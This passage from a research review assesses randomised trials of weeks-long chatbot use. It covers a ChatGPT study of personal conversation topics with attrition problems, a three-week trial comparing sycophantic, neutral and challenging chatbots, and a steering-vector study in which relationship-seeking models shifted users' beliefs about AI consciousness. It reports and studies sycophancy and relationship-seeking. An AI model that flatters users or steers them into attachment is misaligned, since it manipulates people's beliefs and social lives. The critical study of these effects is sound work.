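| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Preference for AI increased significantly more in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Only the personal group also had a significantly larger drop in preference for a human. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial shows the effect of conversation topic, not the effect of using ChatGPT.

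The groups differed before the trial despite random assignment, which is a concern. In the personal group, 31.6% of people already favoured AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce differences this large less than once in 200 trials. The differences may have arisen because the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The others dropped out, missed tasks or surveys, or didn't meet other requirements. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, but they couldn't adjust for everything else that made some people stay.

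Losses on this scale are avoidable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) kept 155 of its 183 participants for three weeks, and 133 of those answered another survey four weeks later. A follow-up like this can also show whether an effect lasts after the experiment ends, which the ChatGPT trial didn't test.

It is also unclear which part of the conversations changed people's preferences. Emotional support accounted for 43.1% of conversations in the personal group and only 9.6% in the open-ended group, yet preference for AI rose by similar amounts, 11.6 and 9.5 percentage points. A few such conversations may be enough, or it may matter that people in the open-ended group could bring up whatever was on their minds. Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, but people who were warming to ChatGPT may have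 shared more feelings for it to validate.

The trial isn't yet evidence about factual or political beliefs, because this analysis measured whom people wanted to talk to. Such a preference can change because people learn something true. In two shorter experiments in the same paper, participants who spent five minutes telling an AI about an emotional experience found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. If they then chose it again, they may have been correcting a mistaken expectation. Someone could also come to like discussing a divorce with ChatGPT without becoming more likely to believe what it says about a tax.

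The shift could still affect beliefs indirectly. A person who takes more problems to a chatbot and fewer to friends gives the chatbot more chances to influence them, and hears less from people who might disagree. But participants only reported what they would choose, and nobody checked whether they talked to their friends less.

### Other trials lasting several weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also includes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, which tests more directly whether agreement makes people surer over time. Every other day, participants discussed a personal topic with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. A fourth group had no chatbot.

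People with the sycophantic chatbot did not feel significantly more or less certain of their own perspectives than people with the neutral one, and certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks. If agreement added a little confidence each time, the sycophantic group should have become steadily more certain than the neutral group. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one, much as Cheng and colleagues found when they compared approval with disapproval. The comparison with the neutral group suggests that such a gap can come largely from the challenge lowering people's certainty.

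Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they may be wrong. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial of this size would probably have detected a difference of 0.2. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more than discussing it with the neutral one did.

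The sycophantic chatbot made participants less satisfied with their social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. They were still more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group.

These null results don't rule out belief drift. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants chose from 16 topics, so they may not have returned to the same belief. Allan Brooks, by contrast, spent three weeks on one idea. A measure of general certainty could miss a person who became much surer of only one claim.

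One set of longer randomised trials, with 3,534 participants in total, did find a change in what people believed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. After four weeks with relationship-seeking versions, people's beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious had shifted, and they saw the chatbot as relatively more like a friend than a tool. The change in beliefs about consciousness looks like a side effect of making the model seek relationships.

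This shows that beliefs can shift over weeks of use, but beliefs about AI may be unusually easy for a chatbot to change. For many people, conversations with chatbots are the main evidence about whether AI is conscious, while their views on immigration or taxes also depend on the news, their work and the people they know.
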